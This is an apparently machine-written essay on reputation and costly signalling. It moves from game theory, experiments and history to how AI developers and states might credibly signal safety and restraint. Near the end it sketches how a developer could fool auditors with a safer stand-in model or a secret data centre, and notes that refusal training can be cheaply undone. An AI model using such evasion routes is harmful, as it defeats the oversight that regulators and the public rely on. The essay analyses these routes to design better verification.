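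Suppose half of all cars need a new engine. The right repair is worth 1 to the motorist and the wrong one is worth −2, and an honest mechanic values repairs in the same way. Motorists initially believe that one mechanic in ten is dishonest. If mechanics had no record to worry about, honest ones would always do the right repair, and a motorist who hired a mechanic without knowing his type could expect 0.85 on average.

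If motorists can see a mechanic's past repairs, each new engine doubles the odds that he is dishonest, because a dishonest mechanic is twice as likely as an honest one to replace an engine. After five in a row, the chance that he is dishonest is 78 per cent, and nobody will hire him, because hiring him is worthwhile only if that chance is below two thirds. If an honest mechanic has replaced four engines in a row, all of them necessary, and the fifth car needs one too, replacing it will end his business. A tune-up would prove him honest, because a dishonest mechanic never does one. If he is patient, he does the tune-up, even though it is the wrong repair.

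The fifth motorist can work this out, so he expects the wrong repair half the time whether the mechanic is honest or not, and doesn't hire him. Replacing four engines in a row is then enough to end the mechanic's business, so the mechanic would avoid replacing the fourth. The same reasoning applies to the third, the second and the first. Motorists never hire him, although nine mechanics in ten are honest and would like to do the right repair.

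Pei notes that in such models a customer who stays away prevents later customers from learning anything about the player, as with the untried cook. A somewhat shorter memory would not help either. *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, a dissertation that varies what motorists can see, shows that the same behaviour persists when they see only recent repairs, as long as the visible record is long enough.

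### Observers who plan ahead

The guarantee also depends on each observer caring only about the current round. Suppose the firm in Mailath's game sells to one patient buyer instead of a series of customers. The firm makes a high effort every round, but the buyer still chooses the cheap product, which gives him 2 a round, even though the expensive one would give him 3. He suspects that the firm will stop making that effort for good once he switches, leaving him with 1 a round.

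If he switched, he would gain 1 once and then lose 1 in every later round, so he doesn't switch. A customer who bought only once would have taken the 3. The firm earns nothing while this lasts, and it can't prove the buyer wrong by making an effort, because he never makes the purchase that would test his suspicion. Wolitzky explains that the firm can convince him that it will keep making an effort while he buys the cheap product, but not that it would continue if he switched. The theorem can therefore fail even if the firm is much more patient than he is.

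A reputation for toughness is less exposed to this problem. An entrant who stays out of the chain store's market gets 0, and the incumbent cannot lower that by changing its behaviour. So if he is convinced that it will fight, he stays out. Wolitzky reports that an incumbent much more patient than its opponent keeps its guarantee in games of this kind.

Noise can help here, although it wears reputations out in the long run. Suppose both sides see only a public result that depends partly on luck, so that any result can follow from any choices. The result will sometimes look as if the buyer has switched when he hasn't. He then learns how the firm reacts to switching, and a sufficiently patient firm can again secure its Stackelberg payoff. Such a firm can also secure this payoff if the buyer thinks it might be a type that punishes him for not switching.

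If the two sides are equally patient, reputation can fail even when they want the same thing. Wolitzky gives an example, from 1997 work by Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas, in which two players each get 1 if both choose B and nothing otherwise, and there is a small chance that each is committed to B. Some equilibria leave both with almost nothing, even though either player could keep choosing B in the hope that the other would follow. Patience makes each player willing to spend longer persuading the other, but it also makes the other willing to wait longer before responding.

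### When the game can end early

Suppose an incumbent must fight six entrants in turn, and each has an even chance of driving it out even if it fights. The incumbent has only a 1 in 64 chance of surviving all six, so however much it values later profits, it will probably not be in business to collect them.

In *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, Luo (2025) studies games in which the players' actions affect the chance that play ends for good. A reputation may then be worthless even to an extremely patient player whose actions everyone can see. Luo shows that the Stackelberg payoff is restored if the player is likely enough to survive that future profits can outweigh the cost of the Stackelberg action, and if observers respond in the same way whenever they hold the same belief about the player's type.

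The second condition matters in a version of the chain-store game in which giving way may end the incumbent's business. If the condition holds, the only equilibrium gives the incumbent its Stackelberg payoff. Without it, entrants may treat two incumbents with identical reputations differently just because everyone expects them to, and some equilibria leave the incumbent with no more than the lowest payoff entrants could force on it. The condition is plausible where strangers can judge an incumbent only by its reputation, but rational players don't have to satisfy it.

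Luo also applies the model to governments that face revolts. When information about their strength is nearly perfect, a government whose average strength is above a certain level gets its Stackelberg payoff, while a government below that level almost surely falls in the first round. Two governments that start out similar may therefore have very different histories.

### When observers can't interpret the record

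The models so far have assumed that observers know how conduct leads to results. In *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, Deb and Ishii (2025) consider consumers who want to buy from firms that don't pollute, but who can't tell whether an environmental label is genuine.

Suppose a genuine label goes to a clean firm in eight years out of ten and to a dirty one in two. A bogus label appeals mainly to firms with something to hide, so dirty firms display it in eight years out of ten and clean ones in two. Consumers think that the label is equally likely to be genuine or bogus, that 1 per cent of firms are committed to being clean, and that ordinary firms are dirty. A clean firm with a genuine label displays it as often as a dirty firm displays a bogus one, so however long consumers watch, they put the chance that the firm is clean at 1 per cent. An ordinary firm therefore gains nothing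 by cleaning up and stays dirty, as consumers expect.

Surprises no longer help because consumers can predict the label well and still not know what it means. Deb and Ishii show that a patient firm can recover its Stackelberg payoff if some further action reveals whether the label is genuine, and if consumers think the firm might be a type that keeps alternating between this action and clean production. One long demonstration at the start is generally not enough, so the firm has to keep repeating the action. Consumers must also have considered this unusual type possible beforehand, which is a demanding assumption.

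Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, finds that reputation survives uncertainty of this kind if observers care directly about the results they see and include the truth among the possibilities they consider. Someone who wants a good meal, for example, doesn't need to know why a restaurant's meals are good. Problems arise in Vong's model when observers have ruled out the truth. For instance, people might credit a central bank's low inflation to favourable conditions because they expect even better results from a truly committed bank.

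In the restaurant example, high effort produces good meals 90 per cent of the time. Suppose customers wrongly believe that a committed restaurant would manage 91 per cent, though they judge ordinary ones correctly. No restaurant can reach 91 per cent, so even one that always makes a high effort eventually looks more like an ordinary restaurant than a committed one. Vong proves that, however small the customers' error, a sufficiently patient restaurant then earns no more than it could if they knew it was ordinary, which is 1.75 here instead of nearly 2.

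But the smaller the error, the more patient a restaurant has to be for this to matter. If customers expect an ordinary restaurant to make the same effort as a committed one, a record of 90 per cent takes nearly 8,000 meals to reduce the odds of commitment by a factor of 100. A restaurant with a discount factor of 0.99 gives almost no weight to anything beyond the first 500 meals, so this would hardly affect it. Vong's result is a serious objection to the theorem as a statement about unlimited patience, but a much weaker one to the claim that a reputation is worth having for a few hundred rounds.

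## What experiments and historical cases show about reputation

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had laboratory participants play a lending game that works much like the chain store game. A single borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender knows what happened earlier and decides whether to make a loan, and a borrower who gets one either repays it or defaults.

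Some borrowers were "honest", meaning that the experimenters paid them more for repaying than for defaulting. Lenders knew what share of borrowers were honest, but not which ones. In one set of sessions the share was a third, and the payoffs were as follows.

| What happens | Lender's payoff | Ordinary borrower's payoff | Honest borrower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The borrower repays | 40 | 60 | 60 |
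| The borrower defaults | −100 | 150 | 0 |
| The lender refuses | 10 | 10 | 10 |

### What the theory predicts for the lending game

A lender gains by lending if the chance of repayment, r, satisfies

40r − 100(1 − r) > 10, which means r > 11/14, or about 79 per cent.

This figure has the same role as b in the chain store entrants' decisions. When n lenders are left, the next one lends if the borrower's reputation for honesty is above (11/14)ⁿ. An ordinary borrower should therefore always repay the first three loans and then default more and more often.

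| Loan | Predicted chance that an ordinary borrower with a clean record defaults |
|---|---|
| First to third | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% |
| Fifth | 35% |
| Sixth | 42% |
| Seventh | 56% |
| Eighth | 100% |

The first four lenders should always lend to a borrower who has repaid so far. After that, a lender should lend 64 per cent of the time if the previous lender was repaid, because that leaves the borrower indifferent between defaulting now and repaying in the hope of another loan.

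### What borrowers and lenders did

Participants played the eight-round game many times, and with practice they came close to the general pattern. Camerer, Ho and Chong, who later reexamined the data, report that lenders learned to lend always in the early rounds and rarely in the last two. Borrowers seldom defaulted early, but if they got a loan in round seven or eight, they usually defaulted. Both tendencies became stronger as the session went on.

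The exact frequencies fitted the theory less well. Borrowers repaid more often, and until later in the game, than it predicted. Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders arrived already believing that 17 per cent of the borrowers with a financial motive to default would behave honestly anyway, a belief the researchers called a "homemade" prior. With a third of borrowers honest by design, this raises the starting reputation from 0.33 to 0.44. The first default should then come on the fifth loan instead of the fourth, and only about 13 per cent of ordinary borrowers should default on it.

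Camerer and Weigelt again estimated about 17 per cent when they made one borrower in ten honest. They then ran sessions with no honest borrowers, and 17 per cent was again the best fit. The agreement across three designs is striking, but they calculated the figure from a small part of the data, mainly the first round in which many borrowers defaulted.

Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, re-estimated the model from every move in the experiments, assuming that players made some share of their moves at random. Because the standard equilibrium predicts no loans at all in the sessions without honest borrowers, it did no better there than coin-tossing. Adding a homemade prior improved the fit a great deal. With the prior included, the estimated share of random moves fell from 48 per cent in the first third of these sessions to 19 per cent in the last third, which suggests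 that people were learning. But the size of the adjustment Schmidt needed varied across experimental designs, so the 17 per cent does not look like a constant of human belief.

### Changing the temptation to default

A theory with an adjustable prior can fit many patterns after the fact, so a harder test is whether it can predict what happens when the payoffs change. In *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, Neral and Ochs (1992) first repeated one of Camerer and Weigelt's designs with six rounds and got similar results. They then reduced what an ordinary borrower gained by defaulting.

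When borrowers have less to gain from default, the equilibrium predicts that they will default as often as before and that lenders will become *less* willing to lend. Most people would guess that borrowers will default less and that lenders will therefore lend more. But a borrower's chance of default has to keep the next lender indifferent between lending and refusing, so it depends on the lenders' payoffs, which have not changed. The lenders' chance of lending has to keep the borrower indifferent between defaulting and repaying, so it depends on how much he gains from default. If default pays 100 instead of 150, defaulting now gains the borrower 40 over repaying, and a later loan on which he can default is worth 90 more to him than a refusal. Lenders should then lend with probability 40/90, or 44 per cent, down from 90/140, or 64 per cent.

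According to Schmidt, both predictions failed. Neral and Ochs found that players responded systematically to the new payoffs, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted. No homemade prior of the kind Camerer and Weigelt proposed could explain this response.

Comparing the two experiments calls for caution because Neral and Ochs had each borrower face the same lender six times in a row, which gives the lender a reason to think ahead that a one-time lender lacks. Yet their first design had this feature too and still produced the familiar pattern. The theory seems to fail in its account of randomising, in which each player's odds depend on another player's payoffs. People do not seem to reason that way, or to learn to act as if they did.

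Players may not need to work out posterior probabilities. Camerer and colleagues propose that lenders learn from experience whether lending is profitable, and that some borrowers understand this and "teach" them by repaying in early rounds. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) tested the idea on about 25,000 decisions from 28 sessions of lending and entry games. The teaching model fitted modestly better than an equilibrium model that allows for mistakes, and both did far better than chance. So the experiments support the claim that people invest in a reputation when later players are watching, but they don't establish how those players form their opinions.

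### The chain store in the laboratory

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) ran the entry game as an experiment in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*. One monopolist, either tough or ordinary, met eight different entrants in turn. Ordinary monopolists often fought early entrants, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no tough monopolists. Selten's argument implies that nobody should fight in such a session if everyone is sure that everyone else is ordinary.

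The more detailed predictions again did badly. Jung and colleagues rejected several of those from Kreps and Wilson's model and found important departures from more general versions of it. Schmidt adds that homemade priors would not explain the departures. In Kreps and Wilson's example with 20 towns, the early entrants stay out without a fight, but the main laboratory result included many early fights, so some entrants had to see toughness before they believed in it.

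In this experiment the monopolist had fighting as an explicit option. Real firms have to set prices, and may not think of using them to fight an entrant. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) consider the design too simplified to support many conclusions about actual markets. They report mixed results from a classroom experiment in which incumbents chose their own strategies, and conclude that researchers still lacked a design that reliably produces predatory pricing. Isaac and Smith (1985) had found no predatory pricing in conditions that were theoretically favourable to it, but their game did not make entrants unsure of the incumbent's type.

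An incumbent may not need to lose money to keep rivals out. In Edlin, Roux and colleagues' *Hunting Unicorns* (2019), incumbents could respond to entry by cutting their prices while staying above cost. The prospect of such cuts discouraged entry and let incumbents charge monopoly prices. Because the cuts cost an incumbent so little, entrants have little reason to doubt the threat, and the incumbent doesn't need much of a reputation for toughness to deter them.

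### Price wars and the price of rivals

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether firms fight price wars to frighten competitors. John McGee made the classic case against this idea in 1958, after reading the trial record of the Standard Oil antitrust case. Suppose a trust sells 90 of every 100 units, its only rival sells the other 10, and the trust pushes the price to $1 below cost. The trust then loses $90 for every $10 its rival loses. The rival can close for a while and return when prices recover, and even if it goes bankrupt, somebody else can buy its factory. McGee argued that buying the rival is cheaper than ruining it, and he concluded from the record that Standard Oil had grown by buying competitors rather than by predatory price-cutting.

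His arithmetic is right for one market and one rival, but it leaves out the gain from what the next rival learns, which Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts later modelled. He also treats fighting and buying as alternatives, although a firm can fight one rival to buy the others for less. Suppose a trust wants to buy ten competitors at 100 each. If a price war against the first costs 150 and persuades each of the other nine to accept 80, the trust saves 180 on those nine, which is more than the war cost.

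Malcolm Burns tested this possibility in 1986 using the American Tobacco Company's purchases of dozens of competitors between 1891 and 1906. Opponents accused the trust of using price wars to force some competitors to sell, while others sold peacefully. Burns estimated that the alleged price wars significantly lowered what the trust paid for their targets, and also lowered what it paid for firms it had never attacked. The second finding bears on reputation because a firm that was never attacked should sell for less only if its owners have drawn a conclusion from what happened to others.

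The American sugar trust also priced below cost, but only when it could do so relatively cheaply. The clearest effect was that new entrants and small rivals sold their businesses for less.

Purchase prices are limited evidence. Burns's classification of the price wars depends on accusations of predation, and a trust may choose to attack firms that are already failing. Low purchase prices also don't show exactly what frightened the sellers. *Predatory Pricing*, a study of strategic theory and legal policy, uses bogus competition in the tobacco industry to illustrate cost signalling, in which a firm cuts prices to make rivals think its costs are low. An owner who believed the trust's costs were low would sell cheaply whether or not he thought it enjoyed fighting. The distinction hardly matters for Kreps and Wilson, since low costs can make an incumbent tough, but it does matter for judging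 whether the trust was bluffing.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns firms that a reputation deterred from entering. A reputation that works perfectly leaves no price wars or purchases for historians to count. Burns could measure a discount on the purchase of existing rivals, but nobody can say how many more rivals there would have been without the reputation.

The dispute has affected American law, where courts have judged price cuts largely by comparing the price with the firm's costs, under a rule named after Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner. Comanor and Frech trace the rule to the view that firms rarely attempt predatory pricing, rarely succeed at it, and are hard to catch when they do. They would treat the rule as only one useful line of inquiry among others. The tobacco and sugar cases give them some support, at least against the claim that no sensible firm would try predatory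 pricing.

### What an established seller's name is worth

Online markets make a seller's record visible to everyone, but comparing sellers with long and short records is misleading, because an experienced seller may also take better photographs and answer questions faster. In 2006 Paul Resnick and three co-authors avoided this problem with a field experiment on eBay. A vintage postcard dealer with an excellent record listed matched pairs of lots, selling one of each pair under his usual name and the other under a new name with little or no history, so the goods and the seller were the same in both cases.

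Buyers were willing to pay 8.1 per cent more when they saw the established name. This difference directly measures how much a reputation for honesty adds to the price, and because the lots were assigned at random, it is more trustworthy than most evidence in this field.

Whether the 8.1 per cent premium keeps a seller honest depends on how long he plans to stay in business. If he kept one buyer's money, sent nothing and lost his reputation as a result, he would gain roughly the price of one lot but lose 8.1 per cent of the price on each later one, so his losses would exceed his gain after 13 sales. A dealer with thousands of lots to sell would therefore be foolish to cheat, but the premium would not deter one who plans to retire next week, just as reputation does not stop an ordinary borrower from defaulting on the eighth loan.

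In a smaller experiment, the researchers compared new sellers who had one or two negative ratings with new sellers who had none. Buyers paid both groups about the same. This surprised the researchers and is hard to reconcile with the theory, because a bad rating should change buyers' beliefs most when they have little other information about the seller. Perhaps buyers distrust all new sellers, or didn't look at the ratings in detail. The comparison was also too small to settle the question.

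### Whether rivals judge states by their past

Governments often justify fighting for something of little value by saying that enemies elsewhere are watching. Wilson, one of the two economists who had solved the chain-store game, warned in *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition* (1987) against assuming that findings about firms apply to governments. He thought market evidence was more useful for refuting general claims about deterrence than for establishing them.

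Two political scientists have denied that rivals pay much attention to a state's past behaviour. One of them, Jonathan Mercer, argued in 1996 that people explain others' conduct according to whether they like it. If a rival stands firm, which they dislike, they attribute it to his character, but if he backs down, as they wanted, they attribute it to his circumstances. A state may therefore acquire a reputation for resolve among its enemies but will rarely acquire the reputation for weakness that its leaders fear. Mercer supported this with a study of diplomatic crises in the decade before the First World War. If he is right, observers do not update by Bayes' rule as entrants do in the chain-store game, where giving way is the one act that entrants can interpret with certainty.

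Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion by a different method in 2005. He read records of leaders' discussions during the crises before the Second World War, the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961, and the Cuban missile crisis. When leaders asked whether an opponent would carry out a threat, they talked about his military power and how much he had at stake, and said very little about whether he had kept his word before. Khrushchev had let more than one ultimatum over Berlin lapse, yet Western leaders continued to take his threats seriously.

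Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disagreed with the sceptics in 2015. Using statistics on military disputes over a long period, they found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges than countries that had stood firm. They argued that the sceptics had looked for the effect of reputation in the wrong place.

Mercer and Press's evidence has a selection problem because they studied crises, and a crisis happens only if a rival has already decided that a challenge is worth the risk. If the rival considered the other state's record in making that decision, the record's effect may no longer be visible once the crisis begins.

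In a hypothetical example, one group of states has a record of standing firm and another has a record of backing down. Rivals have 90 opportunities to challenge each group, 30 each at low, medium and high stakes. A rival makes a challenge only if it estimates the chance of resistance at below one half.

| What is at stake for the state | Chance that a state with a firm record resists | Is it challenged? | Chance that a state that backed down before resists | Is it challenged? |
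|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 30% | Yes | 20% | Yes |
| A moderate amount | 60% | No | 40% | Yes |
| A great deal | 90% | No | 70% | No |

Suppose that states with a firm record face 30 challenges and resist 9, while states that have backed down face 60 and resist 18. The second group meets twice as many challenges, but both groups resist 30 per cent of them. A historian who studied only crises would therefore conclude that rivals learned nothing from a state's record. The historian would also find that rivals challenged firm states because little was at stake, and might reasonably report that they cared about interests and not about the past.

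This argument weakens the sceptics' evidence without proving them wrong. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's study also has a selection problem, because states don't acquire their records at random. A weak army may lead a country to back down and also attract later challenges, even if no rival remembers the first episode. Researchers can adjust for military strength and other measurable factors, but not for everything a neighbouring government knows.

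The statistics are still the better evidence on which states get challenged, because they include the years in which nobody challenged a state. Press's documents tell us more about how leaders think during a confrontation. The two are compatible if a state's record affects whether it is challenged, and current power and interests matter most after that. But fighting for a worthless island to impress distant enemies works only if those enemies apply the lesson to their own disputes with the state, where the stakes are different. The evidence for reputation is weakest on whether rivals do this.

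### Language models as players

Experiments with AI agents so far bear on only one part of the theory. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six language models played the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. All the models defected in a single round. Repeated play led to cooperation, but this declined drastically when partners varied and a model would have to rely on a stranger's record. Binding contracts worked better, as did mediation, in which players may hand their decision to a third party whose plan they know in advance. In *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models failed to choose the socially best action in 39 per cent of high-stakes scenarios, and mediation was the most effective of five remedies. Contracts are probably more robust because they change the payoffs directly, while a reputation helps only if later partners read the record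 and act on it. Both benchmarks mostly tested cooperation, and the models in *GT-HARMBENCH* made single decisions, so they had no reputation to protect. Neither benchmark shows whether a model would fight at a loss to seem tough.

### How much a single lapse costs

The human evidence consistently shows that a record has value. Borrowers with clean records got more loans, the tobacco trust paid less for rivals it had not attacked, a known postcard dealer got higher prices, and states that had stood firm met fewer challenges. There is also looser evidence that reputations are less fragile than in Kreps and Wilson's model. Lenders in Camerer and Weigelt's experiment occasionally lent to someone who had already defaulted, eBay buyers overlooked a bad rating or two, and Western governments continued to take Khrushchev seriously after his deadlines had passed.

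## What makes an AI developer's safety commitment believable

A lender in Camerer and Weigelt's experiment could see whether a borrower had repaid the last loan. An AI developer's record is harder to interpret, because a company may skip its safety tests and go years without an accident, or run them all and still have one. Outsiders therefore have to judge how careful a developer is from what it does before anything goes wrong, much as Spence's employer judged ability from education.

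### The developer's game

Suppose a developer is either careful or careless, and outsiders can't tell which. A regulator decides how closely to supervise it, and a rival company decides whether to slow down or race. The regulator wants to supervise careful developers lightly and careless ones closely. Both types prefer light supervision, so both claim to be careful.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage's essay *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the American election of November 2024, lists what outsiders would need to be confident of to consider a developer careful. The developer must not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others to cause one, or let thieves take its technology. Its statements about risks, and about how people use its systems, must be complete and accurate. It must also have no plans to cause deliberate harm,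 and others must be able to see signs of any change in those plans early enough to act, which a test of today's system can't establish.

The figures in the following example are invented. Being believed is worth 10 to either type.

| Measure | Cost to a careful developer | Cost to a careless developer | Careful developer's net gain if believed | Careless developer's net gain if believed | Who takes the measure |
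|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety policy | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | Both |
| A large safety budget | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | Both |
| Standing access for outsiders | 4 | 15 | 6 | −5 | Only the careful one |

Giving outsiders access hurts the careless developer more because it would have to fix what they found or let them report it. Outsiders can't tell the two types apart by a policy or a budget, since either type would gain by copying the other. Access would also fail to separate the types if being believed were worth enough. At a value of 16, for example, the careless developer would gain 1 by letting outsiders in.

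A careful developer may still prefer not to give outsiders access. Suppose a developer gets 10 if outsiders are sure it is careful, but only 8 if they think there is an 80 per cent chance that it is. If four developers in five are careful and every developer, careful or not, publishes a policy, each keeps 7. A careful one that offered access instead would keep only 6. If only half of developers are careful, a policy leaves a careful one with 4, so it does better by offering access. Careful developers therefore have more reason to offer access when outsiders distrust the industry.

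If outsiders would assume that a developer without a large safety budget is careless, careful and careless developers may both keep paying for one even though it persuades nobody. Job applicants in Spence's model likewise paid for useless education.

### What each measure would cost a careless developer

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined how costly signals could work in AI, a subject it thought had received little public attention. It applied Quek's four mechanisms to military AI, to governments' promotion of "democratic" AI, and to companies' release of language models. CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or monetary loss. This definition fits tying hands better than sunk costs.

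Adding plain statements and verifiable evidence gives a fuller list of what developers can do.

| Mechanism | Example | Cost to a careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | A set of ethical principles | Almost nothing |
| Sunk cost | A new testing facility | The same as a careful developer pays |
| Promise that is costly to break | A pledge to hold back unsafe models, with a penalty | Nothing at first, then the penalty if outsiders catch it |
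| Verifiable evidence | Standing access, or an audit | Repairing its faults or having others learn of them |

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a statement of ethical commitment can't signal ethical intent on its own, because to do so it would have to reliably accompany ethical conduct. There is good reason to doubt that it does. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that the developers who make such statements are private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors.

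CSET classes public commitments to test AI models as tying hands, which is right only if somebody would penalize the company for breaking them. Suppose a developer promises to hold back any model that fails a safety test. A careless developer would gain 10 by breaking the promise, and outsiders would notice one breach in four, so the penalty for a noticed breach must exceed 40 to deter it. A careful developer that would have held the model back anyway can make the same promise without losing anything, just as the honest shopkeeper could offer a refund.

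CSET's examples of sunk costs are investment in testing facilities and licensing requirements for AI algorithms. A licence that the law requires of every company doesn't help tell developers apart, although the requirement may show that the government is serious about supervision.

Reducible costs are more promising. One of CSET's examples is investment in interpretable models. Suppose this costs 6, and a careful developer later saves 5 by fixing the faults it finds, while a careless developer ignores them and saves nothing. The net cost is then 1 for the careful developer and 6 for the careless one. If being believed were worth 4, only the careful developer would invest, but if it were worth 10, both would, and investing would not distinguish them.

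CSET classes long-term verification, and tools that track the chips in data centres, as instalment costs. These measures also produce evidence, which may matter more than the expense, because a careless developer would pay as much for the equipment as a careful one but may have something to hide.

Standing access resembles a proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, to embed independent evaluators in AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) mentions the proposal among the year's ideas for governing advanced AI.

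A careless developer might accept access and then cheat, by showing auditors a safer model than the one it sells or by running a secret data centre. If cheating reduced its cost of access from 15 to 5, it would gain 5 by letting the auditors in. Brundage proposes rewards for whistleblowers anywhere in the world who report such deception. If there were an even chance that an employee would report it, and the developer would then lose 12, cheating would cost it 5 + 6 = 11 on average, so it would refuse access again.

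Brundage compares this with the bounties American regulators pay for reports of financial fraud. Ideally few people would collect one, because few companies would try to cheat. But the scheme would have to avoid rewarding people who spread sensitive technology, or who create the misconduct they report.

### Proof that exposes secrets

Inspectors who can see enough to judge a developer's safety may also see how to copy its products. Suppose this risk adds 8 to the cost of giving them access. Access would then cost a careful developer 12 and gain it 10, so neither careful nor careless developers would agree to it. A regulator who took refusal to mean carelessness would misjudge every careful developer.

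Brundage considers this the basic difficulty for both companies and armed forces. He suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a claim without revealing the evidence behind it. In the example, this would bring the careful developer's cost back towards 4, provided the auditors kept the evidence secret. The law could also require all developers to disclose the same information, so that no company took the commercial risk alone. Or two developers could exchange information a little at a time, each continuing only if the other did.

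Inspections of this kind have precedents. Inspectors visit chemical factories to check that nobody is making weapons there, under rules that protect the owners' intellectual property. American and Soviet scientists once ran a joint experiment to find out whether they could detect underground nuclear tests. Brundage wants similar trials for AI, beginning with companies. He thinks it should help that AI requires large amounts of computing power, which outsiders can track.

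*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for hardware that would let companies or states prove they are honouring their commitments without exposing proprietary information. Such hardware is still a research priority, so developers presumably can't rely on it yet.

### When regulators and rivals draw different conclusions

Rosenstock notes that a public signal may mean different things to workers, competitors, consumers and regulators. A careful developer will delay a release to finish its tests. This reassures a regulator, but a rival may see a chance to release its own product first.

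How a rival reacts to a developer's safety commitment depends on why the rival is racing. Brundage argues that companies cut corners partly because they fear that others will, so evidence of care makes it easier for everyone to be careful. This applies to a rival that races out of fear, but an opportunistic rival that races to win will speed up when it learns that its competitor has slowed down.

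Suppose a careful developer gains 6 by giving outsiders access, as before. A fearful rival would respond by slowing down, which is worth another 3 to the developer. An opportunist would take business worth 9. If p is the chance that the rival is an opportunist, access is worthwhile if

6 + 3(1 − p) − 9p > 0, which means p < ¾.

If the developer is sure that it faces an opportunist, it expects to lose 3 by granting access, so it refuses, although the regulator would have believed the developer. NDTV reported in February 2026 that, according to Amodei, Anthropic lost its market lead by holding back an early version of Claude in 2022. That is one executive's account of his own company, but it illustrates the risk a careful developer faces.

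A developer could instead build a reputation for racing by answering each of its rivals' releases with one of its own. As in the chain-store game, some rivals might decide not to compete. But the regulator can see this record too, and has reason to conclude that the developer won't wait for its safety tests.

A developer could show its restraint to the regulator in confidence. This would avoid encouraging an opportunist, but it also would not reassure a fearful rival.

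*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) describes the same tension between states. A state that wants concessions tries to look more hostile to its rival's goals than it is, while a state that wants to avoid opposition tries to look more compatible with them. Yoder argues that reassurance is harder because a resolved state can often show its resolve with costless signals, whereas showing goodwill usually leaves even an honest state more vulnerable. Honest states may therefore hold back, which makes it easier for dishonest states to pass as honest. By the same reasoning, a developer that refuses to slow down may be careless, or it may be careful but afraid that an opportunist would take advantage.

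Formal models of the AI race suggest another reason to be cautious about interpreting a pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose capabilities can exceed a steadily rising safety level. In one pattern of play, the trailing firm always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance above the safety level, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If the firms are tied, both pause unless they are already too far above the safety level. Whether a firm pauses therefore depends on its position in the race, so pausing is no evidence that it cares more about safety than a firm that keeps racing.

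Rivals do not always speed up when one company slows down. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), companies would not keep a voluntary promise to go more slowly. But if one did, its rivals would slow from 50 to 35 per cent on the model's measure of speed, possibly because they could beat a slower competitor without going as fast.

### How a state might signal restraint

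In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a harder case, in which the sender may soon be too powerful for anyone to punish. They suppose the United States might develop AI that gave it a decisive advantage over every other country. They doubt that this is certain or even possible, but an adversary that feared for its survival might start a war to prevent it. The United States would therefore want to show that it wouldn't use such an advantage to threaten other countries' existence.

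This inverts Fearon's game, in which a state wanted to convince its rival that it would fight. Here a state is either restrained or aggressive, and it wants to convince its adversary that it would not exploit a decisive advantage. It chooses a signal, and the adversary then decides whether to attack. If there is no war, the state gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Let c be what each side would lose in a war, V what an aggressive state would gain by exploiting its advantage, and m the signal's cost. A restrained state would gain nothing by exploiting its advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 4 and V is 10.

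A restrained state would accept a cost of up to 4 in advance to prevent the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 14, because it would also gain 10 after avoiding the war. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. In Fearon's island example, the state that wanted to be recognised would accept a higher cost than its possible imitator, but here it would accept only a lower one. Patell and Guest prove that sunk costs can never separate the types in their game, and instalment costs fail for the same reason.

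A careless AI developer could be in a similar position. If it plans to overtake its competitors by using light supervision, it gains more from being believed than a careful developer does. Expecting developers to have larger safety budgets would then drive the careful developer away first.

By contrast, if the penalty for breaking a promise is at least V (10 in this example), even an aggressive state prefers not to exploit its advantage, so both types make the promise and keep it. The adversary never learns which type it faces, but it has no reason to attack either. Patell and Guest find the same result for a reducible cost, such as a deposit that the state gets back only if it shows restraint.

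These two mechanisms can also separate the types, but only under demanding conditions. The aggressive state must prefer an immediate war both to breaking its promise and to keeping it. In the example, the penalty would have to be at least 14, and leaving the advantage unused would have to lower the aggressive state's payoff by at least 4, perhaps because it fears that the adversary will catch up. This would be a poor way to keep the peace, since the aggressive state reveals itself by accepting a war.

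A large enough penalty is hard to find in practice. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if their own country benefits. Other governments may have no means of punishing a country that dominates them. Powerful AI could also make a country so rich that losing a sum that seems enormous today would hardly matter.

Patell and Guest therefore consider holding assets in escrow, where a third party keeps them and returns them only if the state honours its commitment. A state might wait until it got everything back and then break the commitment, so they suggest assets that it could leave in escrow indefinitely and still use. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. To recover the chips by force, the United States would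 have to attack the host and the adversary at the same time.

Another approach is to remove the option of aggression, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, AI systems could lack dangerous capabilities or refuse to help with an attack, and weapons could be designed to fire only after an enemy had attacked. To be reassured, an adversary would need proof that the known systems were safe and that there were no secret ones. Even then, people with access to a model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests, and a safe system might help to build an unsafe successor.

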